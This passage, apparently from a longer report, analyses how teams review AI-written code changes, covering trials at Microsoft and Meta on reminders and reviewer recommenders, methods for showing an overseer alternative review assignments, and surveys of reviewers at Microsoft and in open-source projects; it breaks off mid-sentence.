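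| Reminder | Pull requests | Average time from opening to closing |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3,856 | 197 hours |
| Basic | 4,117 | 113 hours |
| Addressed to the person holding up the change | 4,383 | 78 hours |

Developers marked 73% of the named reminders as helpful, compared with 44% of the basic ones. Some who got basic reminders replied that they were waiting for a reviewer, or had worked on the change the day before. The estimate of how long a pull request should take probably mattered less. Its average error was 33 hours, compared with 36 hours if the same average figure had been used for every pull request.

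The 61% reduction probably overstates what a team would gain overall. Maddila and colleagues acknowledge that a reminder does not reduce the work needed and that the person reminded puts off something else, which could be a pull request in the group without reminders. The group sizes also differ more than an even three-way draw would plausibly produce, so either the odds of assignment were uneven or something besides chance affected who ended up in each group. The researchers measured calendar time but did not track how carefully people read.

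Meta tested a similar program, which sent chat messages to the reviewers most likely to respond to a stalled diff. Average time in review fell by 7%, and the share of diffs waiting more than three days fell by 12%. The 7% covers all diffs, most of which were never overdue, so it is not directly comparable with Microsoft's figure.

### An extra reviewer for high-risk changes

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials at Meta that focused on the riskiest changes. The risk score comes from a language model trained on Meta's past diffs, including their titles, summaries, test plans and code. The researchers trained it further on diffs labelled 1 or 0 for risk, to estimate whether a change would cause a production incident. The score for a new diff is the probability the model gives to the label 1, and the trials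 treated the top 5% as high-risk. RADAR uses a risk score of the same name to decide which changes can skip human review.

The first trial lasted five weeks and covered 15,794 high-risk diffs. Half went through the usual process. For the other half, the program assigned an extra reviewer, the person ranked first by Meta's existing recommender. An author who tried to merge the diff without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer had to enter a reason in a dialog before going ahead. The author could instead clear the check by adding a safe way to switch the change off or by revising the diff until its score fell below the threshold.

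Engineers complained that the extra reviewer was often not the best person, so the researchers built a new recommender. The old one had learned to predict who would act on a diff. The new one learned from a score that combined several signs of a good reviewer:

- time spent on the author's earlier diffs (35%)
- experience with the files (25%)
- comments on relevant diffs (15%)
- past comments and reviews exchanged with the author (20%)
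- how recent all this was (5%)

The second trial compared the two recommenders for two weeks on 5,372 diffs from the riskiest 2.5%. Both groups got an extra reviewer and the dialog.

| Measure | Trial 1: adding a reviewer and a dialog | Trial 2: new recommender |
|---|---:|---:|
| Diffs that ended below the risk threshold | +9.6% | No clear change |
| Abandoned diffs | +13.1% | No clear change |
| Comments | +6.2% | No clear change |
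| People commenting | +5.6% | +6.2% |
| Viewing time | +1.0% | +10.8% (weak evidence) |
| Time from publishing to merging | +0.45% | No clear change |
| Comments by the recommended reviewer | Not compared | +9.9% |
| Approvals by the recommended reviewer | Not compared | +7.8% |

In the first trial, reviews became a little deeper and almost no slower. But the program added a person to every treated diff, and the number of people commenting rose by only 5.6%. If a diff normally has two commenters, that is one more commenter on about one diff in nine. Most of the added reviewers must have written nothing or taken someone else's place. The 1% rise in viewing time also suggests that they added little reading.

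The lower risk scores are harder to interpret. Authors had a reason to get their scores below the threshold, and the model reads the summary and test plan as well as the code, so rewording those might lower the score without making the code safer. More abandoned diffs could mean that authors dropped bad changes, or that they gave up on good ones because of the extra work. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the extra reviewer from that of the dialog, so a company that added only the reviewer might get a smaller effect.

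The second trial is easier to interpret because only the recommender differed. The new recommender picked people who took a more active part, but it did not clearly change the total number of comments or the final risk scores. More approvals do not necessarily mean better reviews. The longer viewing time suggests that people were not simply approving faster, although the increase does not meet the 1% significance level Meta used in its earlier trials.

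Neither trial measured defects, as Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge. Incidents are rare, so measuring them takes a much larger trial. If 1% of high-risk diffs cause an incident and an extra reviewer prevents a fifth of those incidents, a trial would need about 35,000 diffs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many at the rate of the first trial would take about five months, which seems feasible for Meta. Planting known faults in both groups would give an answer sooner.

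### Whether the results apply to AI-written changes

Neither of the high-risk trials reports separate results for AI-written and human-written changes. Meta could probably produce them, at least roughly. Adams and colleagues write that RADAR sorts every diff by whether a person or a bot authored it, because the two differ in risk and volume. The split would be imperfect, since people also use AI to write code under their own names.

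The recommenders might do worse on agents' changes because they depend so much on the relationship between author and reviewer. In the newer recommender, 55% of the training score comes from a candidate's history with the author. When an agent submits a change by itself, the recommender could pick whoever has read the most of that agent's code. That reviewer may know the agent's typical mistakes, or may just be the one who always gets its changes. Using the history of the person who gave the agent its task would avoid this, but would favour that person's usual colleagues even when the agent was working on unfamiliar code.

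Reviewers may also respond differently to AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports a survey in which people were less willing to accept AI-generated revisions without an explanation, even when the automated tests passed. Naming a reviewer could still speed up the first response while the rest of the review takes longer.

Meta's code volume has also grown since its three earlier trials ended in 2023, with agents driving much of the recent growth. Naming one reviewer helps when a change is waiting because nobody has taken responsibility for it, but if everyone on the team already has a full queue, it mostly affects which change waits.

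### Small teams, volunteers and other kinds of output

A small team has less need for a recommender. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* cites research in which the suggestions were already obvious to the code's author 52% of the time at Microsoft and 63% at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. In a team of five, they would be obvious even more often. The team can still have a bystander problem if requests go to a shared channel, but a rota that names each day's reviewer would deal with it with almost no effort.

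Such a team would struggle to confirm the benefit with its own trial. If review times vary as much as in the exponential queue described earlier, detecting an 11.6% reduction with 80% probability takes more than 1,000 changes in each group, or about a year for a team that reviews 40 changes a week. It would be more sensible to adopt the rota and check that changes no longer sit for days without a response.

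Volunteer projects differ more from Meta, where reviewing colleagues' code is part of the job. A volunteer can ignore a request without consequences, and naming one reviewer could slow the review if others then leave the change alone. The same paper cites a study of four open-source projects in which past participation and experience best predicted whether someone would respond to a review request. A project could therefore name only recently active people, and reopen the request to everyone if nobody answers within a few days. Trials at companies cannot show how many volunteers would resent being assigned work.

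The bystander problem can also delay review of other AI outputs, such as AI-drafted letters in a shared inbox, so naming one person to check each letter is worth trying there too. Viewing time is a poorer guardrail for such work. Someone who checks a court filing properly spends much of the time looking up the cited cases, which time on the filing's own page doesn't include. The office could instead record which citations the reviewer opened, or count how many planted errors people catch before and after the change.

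Meta's method for choosing which changes get an extra reviewer is harder to copy, because it depends on a large record of changes and the incidents they caused. Few offices have such a record for letters or reports. They could instead use fixed rules based on the possible consequences, like those Kang proposes for banks, and require a second named reviewer wherever a mistake would be hard to undo.

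## Whether showing an overseer several possible assignments helps

Code authors at Meta choose reviewers for one change at a time, but an overseer may have to plan a whole day's reviews together. A program can compute many good assignments for that batch, and the overseer could see only the best one, a few, or dozens. The question is whether seeing more than one improves the overseer's final choice enough to justify the time spent comparing them.

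An overseer can improve on the program's top assignment only if "better" includes things that nobody entered into the program. The top assignment already has the program's highest score, so picking another can only lower the score.

In the most relevant studies, people chose drone designs or chemical experiments rather than review assignments, so the results apply only loosely here. Meta's workload trial weakly suggests that people use their own judgment when they have alternatives, but every author in the trial saw a list of alternatives, so it doesn't show what difference the list made.

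### What a score leaves out

Suppose an overseer has three AI-written changes and three reviewers, who can each review one change. The table gives invented chances of catching an error.

| Reviewer | Billing | Search | Login |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dana | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Eli | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Fay | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

If each change contains one error, the six possible plans score as follows.

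| Billing | Search | Login | Expected catches | Pairings shared with the top plan |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Dana | Eli | Fay | 2.20 | 3 |
| Eli | Dana | Fay | 2.18 | 1 |
| Fay | Dana | Eli | 2.15 | 0 |
| Fay | Eli | Dana | 2.05 | 1 |
| Dana | Fay | Eli | 2.00 | 1 |
| Eli | Fay | Dana | 1.88 | 0 |

The overseer knows two things that the program does not take into account. Dana wrote the instructions for the agent that produced the billing change, so she would be checking her own idea. Fay leaves the company on Friday, and the login change will need several rounds of revision. The top plan has both problems, and the runner-up still assigns Fay the login change. The third plan avoids both, with only 0.05 fewer expected catches.

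That difference is too small to measure in practice. Estimating one reviewer's catch rate on one kind of change to within five percentage points takes about 290 planted faults. The program's ranking of the top three plans is therefore close to arbitrary, but the overseer's two facts are reliable.

A list of non-dominated assignments would not include the third plan, because the top plan beats it on expected catches, the only objective here. To find plans that are better for other reasons, the program has to search plans that score slightly below the best.

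### Searching for plans that differ

*Modeling to generate alternatives* is a family of methods for generating several possible assignments. Planners first used these methods for problems such as land use. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (Crozier, 2025) describes the steps.

1. Find the plan with the best score.
2. Decide how much of that score to give up.
3. Among the plans that still qualify, find one that differs as much as possible from those already found.
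4. Repeat until the search returns a plan it has found before.

The oldest version, *hop, skip and jump*, measures difference by counting reused parts. For review assignments, let *A*ᵢⱼ be 1 if reviewer *j* gets output *i* and 0 otherwise, and let *n*ᵢⱼ be the number of earlier plans with that pairing. The program then has to

$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_{i,j} n_{ij}A_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{score}\ge \text{best score}-\delta,$$

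where δ is the accepted loss.

With δ at 0.10, the top three plans in the example qualify. The first search returns the plan with Fay on billing, which shares no pairing with the top plan. The next returns the plan with Eli on billing, which shares one pairing with each of the other two. A third search repeats an earlier plan, so the program stops and shows the overseer all three plans.

Another version gives every pairing a random weight and looks for the qualifying plan with the lowest total weight. The searches can run at the same time, but they may return similar plans.

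Crozier used these methods on electricity grids, where operators decide which lines to switch on. Operators often plan with a simplified model of the physics, and its best plan sometimes cannot work on the real grid. On 13 networks where this happened, searching for alternatives always found a workable plan. In both this problem and the overseer's, the best plan fails for a reason the model omits. But Crozier could test each alternative automatically against the full physics, whereas an overseer has to think each one through.

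Crozier also found that the measure of difference strongly affected how many solutions the search found and how good they were. Counting reused lines rewards switching lines off, which leaves a sparser network that is more likely to fail. In review, the same count could reward leaving outputs unreviewed, within the accepted loss. An overseer should therefore decide which outputs get a review before searching for different ways to assign them.

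Another weakness of counting pairings is that it treats every swap as equally important. Swapping two interchangeable reviewers counts as a new plan, even though the overseer would see no difference.

### Choosing a set to suit unstated preferences

Li and Zhu (2024), in *Balancing Optimality and Diversity*, try to define difference by what the person choosing might care about. They call their method *generative curation*. The value of a plan *A* to the overseer is

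$$\ell(A)=Y(A)+U(A),$$

where *Y* is the part the program can score and *U* is everything else. The program offers *m* plans with similar *Y*, and the overseer picks the one with the highest total. Li and Zhu show that the expected value of that pick is close to the average *Y* of the plans plus the expected highest *U* among them. The error is at most twice the amount by which the plans' scores typically differ.

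The program cannot see *U*, so Li and Zhu treat it as random, with a spread σ and a correlation ρ between any two plans. A high correlation means that an overseer who likes one plan will probably like the other. With two plans, the expected gain from having a choice is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}.$$

A second plan that is nearly a copy of the first (ρ = 0.9) adds 0.18σ, while an unrelated one adds 0.56σ. If σ equals half a caught error, the unrelated plan adds about 0.28 caught errors per decision, far more than the 0.05 lost by moving to the third plan in the example.

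Additional plans help less and less. Li and Zhu prove that the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 ln *m*), which grows slowly with *m*. With unrelated plans, the gain is 0.85σ for three, 1.27σ for six and 1.87σ for twenty. Going from one plan to three therefore adds more than going from six to twenty.

The best kind of variety depends on how the overseer's preferences vary across plans. If no plans are known to be more alike than others, the program should sample all of them equally. If preferences change smoothly with one feature, such as the share of work that goes to senior staff, it should offer the two extremes, because the overseer's view of those largely determines her view of the middle. If small changes can matter a lot, it should cover the whole range, with some extra weight on the extremes.

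Review assignments probably belong in the last group, since moving Fay off one change can make a bad plan acceptable. The method draws plans independently, which is awkward for short lists. With two plans and two extremes, it would offer the same plan twice half the time. A version that adds plans one by one and rejects repeats would suit an overseer better.

Li and Zhu tested the method on three artificial problems, with 20 options each time. They measured *regret*, the gap in value between the best possible option for the simulated person and the best one in the set.

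| Method | Curve | Surface | Packing a bag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Generative curation | 0.002 | 0.695 | 0.049 |
| Options as far apart as possible | 0.110 | 1.41 | 0.424 |
| Best score only | 0.261 | 1.70 | 0.696 |
| Random options | 0.215 | 2.21 | 1.31 |

Curation clearly did best, but the test favoured it. The simulated preferences followed the same kind of statistical model the method assumes, and the simulated person always picked the best of the 20 options without effort. The results therefore show that the program can put a good option in the set, but not that a person would find it.

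The paper's most persuasive example is a real planning problem. Atlanta's police wanted to divide 78 small areas into six patrol zones with similar workloads. An optimisation model found the most even division, but the police rejected it because its boundaries cut off access to some highways. Li and Zhu later ran their method on the same data. The old zones had a workload variance of 16.77, while four plans from the method had variances from 7.99 to 8.73. One of the four, at 8.01, closely resembled the plan the police had adopted in 2019.

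That resemblance is encouraging, but no police officer chose from the four plans. In a further test on the Atlanta data, with five options and simulated preferences, curation had the lowest regret only when its assumed σ was between 10 and 1,000. That range is wide, so a rough guess at σ might be good enough.

The overseer's choices could also improve later suggestions. If she picks the plan that scores 2.15 over the one that scores 2.20, her unstated reasons must be worth more than 0.05 catches. Li and Zhu show how to use such comparisons to update the estimates for similar plans. This would work well for lasting preferences, such as keeping apart two people who work badly together, but badly for Fay's departure, because the program might keep avoiding similar assignments after the reason to avoid them had gone.

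### What happens when people compare more options

All of this assumes that people choose equally well from any number of options. *Choice overload* is the idea that, beyond some point, more options lead to worse decisions or none at all.

Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, recruited 156 students, 29 of whom were drone hobbyists or pilots. Each had to pick the best AI-generated drone in three design problems, with 2, 8 and 16 options. They saw every problem with pictures only, with performance figures only, and with both. The table shows how often they picked the design that a standard scoring method ranked first.

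| Options | Random guess | Pictures only | Figures only | Both |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 50% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 63.8% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.3% | 47.5% | 30.0% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 0.6% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

This is weaker evidence of overload than it first appears, though Xu and colleagues recommend limiting how many options people see at once. They acknowledge that they did not set out to vary the number of options. Each number came with a different design problem, and the two-option problem was much easier. One drone hovered longer, lifted more and cost less than the other, so participants had no trade-off to make.

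The larger problems did involve trade-offs. With 16 options, the top-ranked drone lifted 241 kg and cost $1,584. Almost a quarter of the participants who saw only figures preferred one that lifted 66 kg, hovered nearly as long and cost $646. The scoring method counted this choice as wrong, but it gave equal weight to cost, hover time and two nearly identical measures of lift, so lift counted twice. Someone who cared more about price could reasonably choose the cheaper drone.

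The share of people who pick the top option is also a harsh measure, because it tends to fall as options are added, even if everyone picks something nearly as good. For an overseer, the value of the chosen plan matters more than its rank.

The evidence for the effect of the display is more convincing, because participants saw the same options in every format. Adding pictures to the numbers lowered accuracy in all three problems. In the problem with two options, 155 participants chose the better-scoring drone when they saw only numbers, and 55 of them switched to the more conventional-looking one when they also saw pictures. Some may have had sound doubts about how an odd design would fly, while others may just have disliked its looks. The study cannot separate these reasons, and the same ambiguity arises whenever an overseer departs from the program's top plan.

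Xu and colleagues suggest that comparing 8 or 16 designs exceeds people's working memory, which some research puts at about four items and older work at about seven. But an overseer who has the assignments on a screen does not have to remember them all, so these figures are a weak basis for limiting how many to show. The time the overseer has may matter more.

Limited time could reduce the benefit of choice. Suppose the error in the overseer's impression of a plan grows as she spends less time on it, and that if she spent all her time on one plan, the variance of the error would be half the variance of *U*. Dividing her time among *m* plans multiplies the error variance by *m*, so the expected gain from unrelated plans is a perfect judge's gain divided by √(1 + *m*/2).

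| Plans shown | Gain with perfect judgment | Gain with a fixed total time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.40σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 0.54σ |
| 6 | 1.27σ | 0.63σ |
| 8 | 1.42σ | 0.64σ |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 0.56σ |

The size of the error is invented, so the peak around eight plans has no special meaning. But the example shows why a few plans can provide most of the benefit. Three plans give more than four fifths of the highest possible gain, and twenty are hardly better than three.

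### From three alternatives to six

In *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024) ran a simulation that shows how much depends on this assumption. Their program proposes several options for the next experiment in a series, such as new settings for a chemical reactor. The options are promising and clearly different, and they always include the one it rates highest. An expert then picks one.

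In simulations on a standard test problem, offering six alternatives instead of three generally led to good solutions faster. Savage and del Rio Chanona point out that the simulations ignore how much harder six options are for a person to compare. Some of their simulated experts picked the best option with the same probability however many options there were. In the calculation above, going from three plans to six adds 0.42σ for a perfect judge but only 0.10σ for one with a fixed amount of time.

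A simulated expert who always picked the worst option did slightly worse with six alternatives than with three. In another test, without measurement noise, an expert had to pick the best option 75% of the time to beat the program alone. With moderate noise, picking it 25% of the time was enough to match the program. A bad choice among review assignments is less risky if every plan on the list scores close to the best, because the accepted loss limits how much that choice can reduce expected accuracy.

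Savage and del Rio Chanona also tried the method with six chemical engineering postgraduates on two simulated design tasks. On average, the students found better solutions than the program did alone, although in the reactor task their lead shrank over time. The students could also suggest up to eight experiments before the program started, and in one task much of the improvement came at that stage. No group worked with a single proposal, so the comparison doesn't show how much the alternatives helped.

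A list of fixed alternatives gave some students no good way to say what was wrong. One said, "I wish I could say that I don't like any of the solutions." Another knowingly picked a poor option to stop the program from proposing it again.

A list can also steer the overseer's choice. If all three plans give Fay the login change, the overseer may feel that she chose freely when the program has already settled the point that matters. An overseer who sees a cheap plan, an expensive one and one in between may pick the middle one because it looks safe. Adding a more extreme plan could then change her choice without giving her any new information about the others.

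### One plan that the overseer can change

The overseer could instead start from a single plan and correct it. *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being* (Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for financial analysts, who check possible errors in trading data before a fund publishes its daily price. The system estimates how long each analyst would need for each task by multiplying the average time for that type of task by its complexity and dividing by the analyst's efficiency. It then searches for an allocation that gets the most important tasks done in the hours available. It can also account for which tasks analysts prefer and how likely each possible error is to be real, since analysts find real errors more rewarding to work on.

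Managers get one recommended allocation and may change it. The program has to work quickly because tasks and circumstances change during the day. It also accounts for tasks already assigned or partly finished. A manager could therefore set the pairings she cares about and have the program plan the rest.

In the example with Dana, Eli and Fay, the overseer starts with the top plan and rules out Dana for billing. The program returns the plan that scores 2.18. The overseer then rules out Fay for login, and the program returns the plan that scores 2.15. After two corrections, she reaches the same plan that the search for alternatives found, without having to compare three plans at once.

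Recalculating after each correction matters because an overseer working by hand would probably just exchange Dana and Fay. That also avoids both problems, but it scores only 2.05 because it puts Dana on the change where she is weakest. Such losses would be much harder to see in a batch of forty outputs.

Corrections work best when the overseer can say what is wrong. Alternatives are more useful when she has only a vague dislike of a plan, or assumes that changing it would lose too many catches. Seeing that a completely different plan yields 0.05 fewer catches could persuade her to ask for a change she otherwise wouldn't. Corrections suit the highway problem in Atlanta better, since anyone who knows the roads could spot it on a single map and ask for a new plan that keeps access open.

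Duckworth and colleagues report that their program did better than simple rules and current working practice. Because they simulated managers' allocations for the comparison with current practice, it cannot show whether real managers improve the program's plan when they alter it. Managers might fix a real problem, or they might give the interesting work to their favourites.

Existing software may be better at showing plans than at letting people change them. *From Information to Choice* (Oral, Chawla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 88 visualisation tools for decision-making. Most displayed the options and criteria clearly but offered limited ways to change them, and few let people express how much each criterion mattered.

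Until someone tests these approaches against each other, a sensible default is to show the overseer the top plan, let them rule out or lock in pairings, and then recalculate. Two clearly different plans with nearly the same score could be one click away, each with a note on its disadvantages. This takes little extra time when the top plan is fine.

### A trial that would settle the question

Researchers could run a trial in which experienced team leads assign reviewers to realistic batches of AI-written changes. Each lead would receive ordinary messages containing information that the program lacks. Some messages would matter, such as one about a reviewer's last day, and others would be irrelevant. Because the researchers would know all the facts, they could score every plan against them and tell useful knowledge from mere preference, which was not possible in the drone study.

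The trial would randomly assign each batch to one of five conditions.

| What the overseer sees | Can she change it? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The top plan | Yes | Baseline |
| The three highest-scoring plans | Yes | Tests more plans without deliberate variety |
| Three varied plans | Yes | Tests variety |
| Eight varied plans | Yes | Tests for overload |
| Three varied plans | No | Tests the value of corrections |

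Every batch should appear in all five conditions, with different leads, so that easy batches don't all end up in one condition. The researchers can also score the program's top plan with no human changes to see whether the leads improve on it. In some batches, none of the background facts should matter. If leads still depart from the top plan in those batches, the researchers can measure how much the needless changes lower the score.

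The main outcome should be the value of the final plan minus the value of the overseer's time, which can be measured by the reviews she could have done instead. In an earlier example, reviewing a new feature stopped 0.14 errors on average. If such a review takes half an hour, spending six extra minutes comparing plans means stopping about 0.03 fewer errors, and spending twenty extra minutes means stopping about 0.09 fewer. Showing eight plans is worthwhile only if it improves the assignment by more than that. If the outputs' reviews are held up while she decides, the trial should subtract the harm from that delay too.

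The trial would need about 400 decisions in each condition, or 2,000 in total, which a hundred leads could supply by making twenty each. This assumes that plan values have a standard deviation of 0.5 catches, that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 catches between two conditions, and that the decisions are independent. Decisions by the same person are usually somewhat alike, but comparing each lead's results across conditions would account for much of this similarity.

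The researchers could test for steering by keeping two plans the same and varying the third. If leads' preference between the two unchanged plans depends on the third, the makeup of the list is influencing them. Varying the order of the plans would show whether leads favour whichever comes first.

Researchers could run a follow-up study in a working team by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers catch under each condition. They should switch the whole team to a different condition each week, so that no reviewer works under two conditions at once. The study should last a few months, since overseers may compare plans carefully at first and later accept the top one without looking, as some people do with permission prompts.

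## Surveys and interviews: how reviewers ration their own attention

Reviewers decide when to open a change, how closely to read it and when to stop, whatever an overseer plans. Software logs show little of this, so researchers have asked reviewers about it. Their answers describe habits and opinions, but can't show how many faults they catch.

### What reviewers find hard

The largest of these studies took place at Microsoft, where developers have wide access to AI tools. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, first interviewed 24 developers, mainly those who had commented on the most pull requests in two large repositories. In July and August 2026 they emailed a survey to 28,130 randomly chosen people who had recently commented on code, and 2,590 (about 9%) responded. People with strong views on AI may have been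 more likely to reply, and all respondents worked for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

Among people who had reviewed code before AI wrote much of it, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. The table shows how often they ran into particular problems compared with before. Between 242 and 317 people answered each question.

| Problem | More often now | Less often now |
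|---|---:|---:|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

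Descriptions of code changes have improved, probably because AI tools now write them where authors used to leave them blank. But a fuller description doesn't mean the author understands the change.

The interviewees gave a bleaker account than the survey respondents. They complained of authors who ignored comments and repeated the same mistakes, while respondents said both had become slightly less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may be due to the interviewees' heavy review loads and to old code in one of their repositories, which AI tools handle badly. An overseer who asks only the busiest reviewers will probably hear about worse conditions than most reviewers face, although the busiest reviewers also have the least time to spare.

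Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards design and purpose and away from details. Interviewees attributed this both to AI tools, which now catch many small faults before a person looks, and to having too much code to read line by line. The tools free reviewers to do better work, but the volume of code means that some lines go unread.

### When nobody can explain the intent

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked for causes in practitioners' blog posts and Reddit threads. They took a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026, had language models label the claims, and worked out by hand how the claims were related. Their conclusions are hypotheses, because some of the texts promote products, some may be AI-written, and a public argument is not a record of what happened in a team.

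One proposed cause is lost intent. Reviewers normally compare a change with what its author meant to do. If a developer types a short request and an agent makes dozens of choices, many of those choices may have no intention behind them. Suppose the agent makes a program retry failed payments three times. The reviewer can't tell whether three is a business requirement or a guess, and the developer may not know either. Working out the purpose from the code takes time, and a reviewer who gets it wrong can approve code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. Practitioners also describe this work as draining.

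The Microsoft survey supports part of this account. 42% of respondents said they now spent extra time on poorly explained changes more often, while 25% said they did so less often. But there was no clear change in how often missing reasoning kept them from reviewing effectively. Missing reasoning may slow reviewers down more than it makes them less accurate, though people are poor judges of the faults they overlook.

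Practitioners also blame the polish of AI-written code, which often looks clean and professional and can make a reviewer relax. Distrust makes reviewers more alert but slows the review. Agarwal and colleagues also propose a longer-term loop, in which reviewers who hurry learn less about the code and so review it less well later. If that is right, the catch rate *r* in the ranking rule falls over months as well as within a single tiring session.

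Agarwal and colleagues found that, in their sample of GitHub projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. This measure doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the changes, and it depends on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as a reviewer.

### Using AI to review does not go with an easier workload

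In a survey at Microsoft, 82% of respondents had used AI to help them review. Most respondents said that AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet Newman and colleagues found that neither using AI review nor seeing its comments was linked to less trouble keeping up. People who had used AI review reported slightly more trouble.

The most likely explanation is that overloaded people turn to AI for help. One interviewee built a review agent because reviews could have filled an eight-hour day. People can also fall further behind even when reviews get faster. If each review takes 20% less time but 40% more changes arrive, the total work rises by 12%.

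The comparison can't show what would happen without AI review, because 93% of respondents had already seen an automated reviewer comment on changes they were reviewing. It still gives an overseer reason to doubt that buying such a tool will be enough. More than half of those asked said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient.

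Newman and colleagues also asked about other remedies. People marked those they had used or seen in use, and picked the two most helpful.

| Remedy | Used or seen | Picked as most helpful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors give more context on their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
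| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| The change must be ready before anyone requests a review | 41% | 15% |
| The team assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The team holds training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |
| The team has a tool or process for deciding what to review first | 17% | 8% |

The right-hand column partly reflects how common each remedy is. Few respondents had seen training sessions. But if respondents chose only from remedies they had seen, about five in six of those who had seen training sessions put them in their top two, compared with about two in three for self-review by authors. Training may therefore deserve more attention than its low position suggests. These answers are all opinions about what helps, and reviewers have an interest in authors doing more of the work.

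### What reviewers want before they start

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 people from 31 countries. The researchers emailed reviewers from open-source projects, including some known to receive agent-written code, and advertised on LinkedIn. They could not calculate a response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Most respondents (78%) had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests.

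Before reviewing an AI-authored change, 66.5% of respondents wanted it to pass its automated tests, 56.9% wanted a clear description or statement of intent, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria whoever wrote the change, and 13.4% said they reviewed AI-authored changes last. Respondents could choose several answers, so these groups overlap.

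Reviewers' most common reason for putting off a review was a vague or generic AI-generated description (64.9%). About half put off very large changes that the author had not broken down, and about half put off changes in behaviour without tests. Another 46.4% put off unfamiliar code with no explanation. A third were more likely to wait if the contributor had not answered earlier review comments.

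The survey also asked how willing people were to accept a change without further explanation if it passed its tests. The table shows the share who said "likely" or "very likely".

| Change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Routine cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
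| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The kind of change generally mattered more than who wrote it. The exception was restructuring, where automated tests may miss a change in behaviour and reviewers have to rely more on the author's understanding. The survey probably exaggerates the effect of authorship, because the question about human-written code always came first and the one about AI-written code put more emphasis on human explanation.

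People may also describe stricter standards than they follow. At the company with the mandate to double output, reviewers approved almost half of all pull requests without commenting.

### Fairness to newcomers

Reviewers can draw on the past work of contributors they know, but newcomers have no such record. AI makes it harder to tell a careful beginner from someone who only pasted in a prompt. About 61% of respondents called low-effort AI-generated changes from newcomers a problem, and 26% called them a major one.

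When respondents suspect that a newcomer has submitted such a change and will not stay to maintain it, 55.6% would first ask the person to show that they understand it. 38.1% would want a discussion before any code arrives, and 33.1% would set a higher quality bar than for regular contributors. Only 12.6% would close a change because it looked like unedited AI output, although research cited in the paper found that closing such changes aggressively is the most common defence in projects' written policies. Respondents may be less lenient in practice than they said, or projects may resort to closure only when they are overwhelmed.

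In principle, newcomers can earn trust quickly. Respondents gave most weight to a professional response to feedback, which 82.4% rated highly influential, and evidence of testing (81.2%). Far fewer (23.4%) gave an active GitHub profile that rating. But if a reviewer sets a change aside because of its description, its author may never receive feedback or get the chance to show any understanding. This could easily happen to someone who uses AI to tidy up poor English.

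Turning people away does harm that is hard to measure. The paper cites Afroz and colleagues, who studied 294 projects and estimated that one-time contributors' merge rate was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Some of that could reflect worse contributions. In another study it cites, casual contributors made up almost half of all contributors to popular projects but only 1.7% of the commits. A project could lose nearly all of them without noticing much immediate difference in its code, then find in a few years that nobody new has become a maintainer.

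The survey's researchers argue that fair treatment does not require equal review time. They think a project can fairly close a poorly prepared change if it tells the contributor what is missing and lets them reopen it with evidence. This standard seems reasonable because it limits the reviewer's effort without making the first rejection final.

### Asking submitters to do more of the checking

Both surveys suggest moving work from reviewers to the people who submit changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* uses the term *reviewability debt* for the work a reviewer inherits when a change looks complete but lacks a reason, a test or an owner. One respondent said it feels unfair "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour."

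The case for asking authors to explain their changes is strong when the author knows something the reviewer would have to work out. If fifteen minutes of explanation saves each of two reviewers twenty minutes, the team saves twenty-five minutes overall. But an author can also have AI write the explanation in seconds, which gives the reviewer another text to doubt. Evidence tied to the particular change is harder to fake convincingly. Respondents suggested a test that fails before the change and passes after it, a performance measurement, or a plan for undoing a database change.

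One source on how well submitters check their agents' work is *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, which is based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise their own coding agents. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, recruited through professional contacts and referrals, and 12 of the 17 developers also worked there. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so developers' habits may have changed.

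These developers put much of their effort in before the agent wrote anything. They restricted what it could do, agreed on a plan with it, and split the task into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards, many relied on shortcuts:

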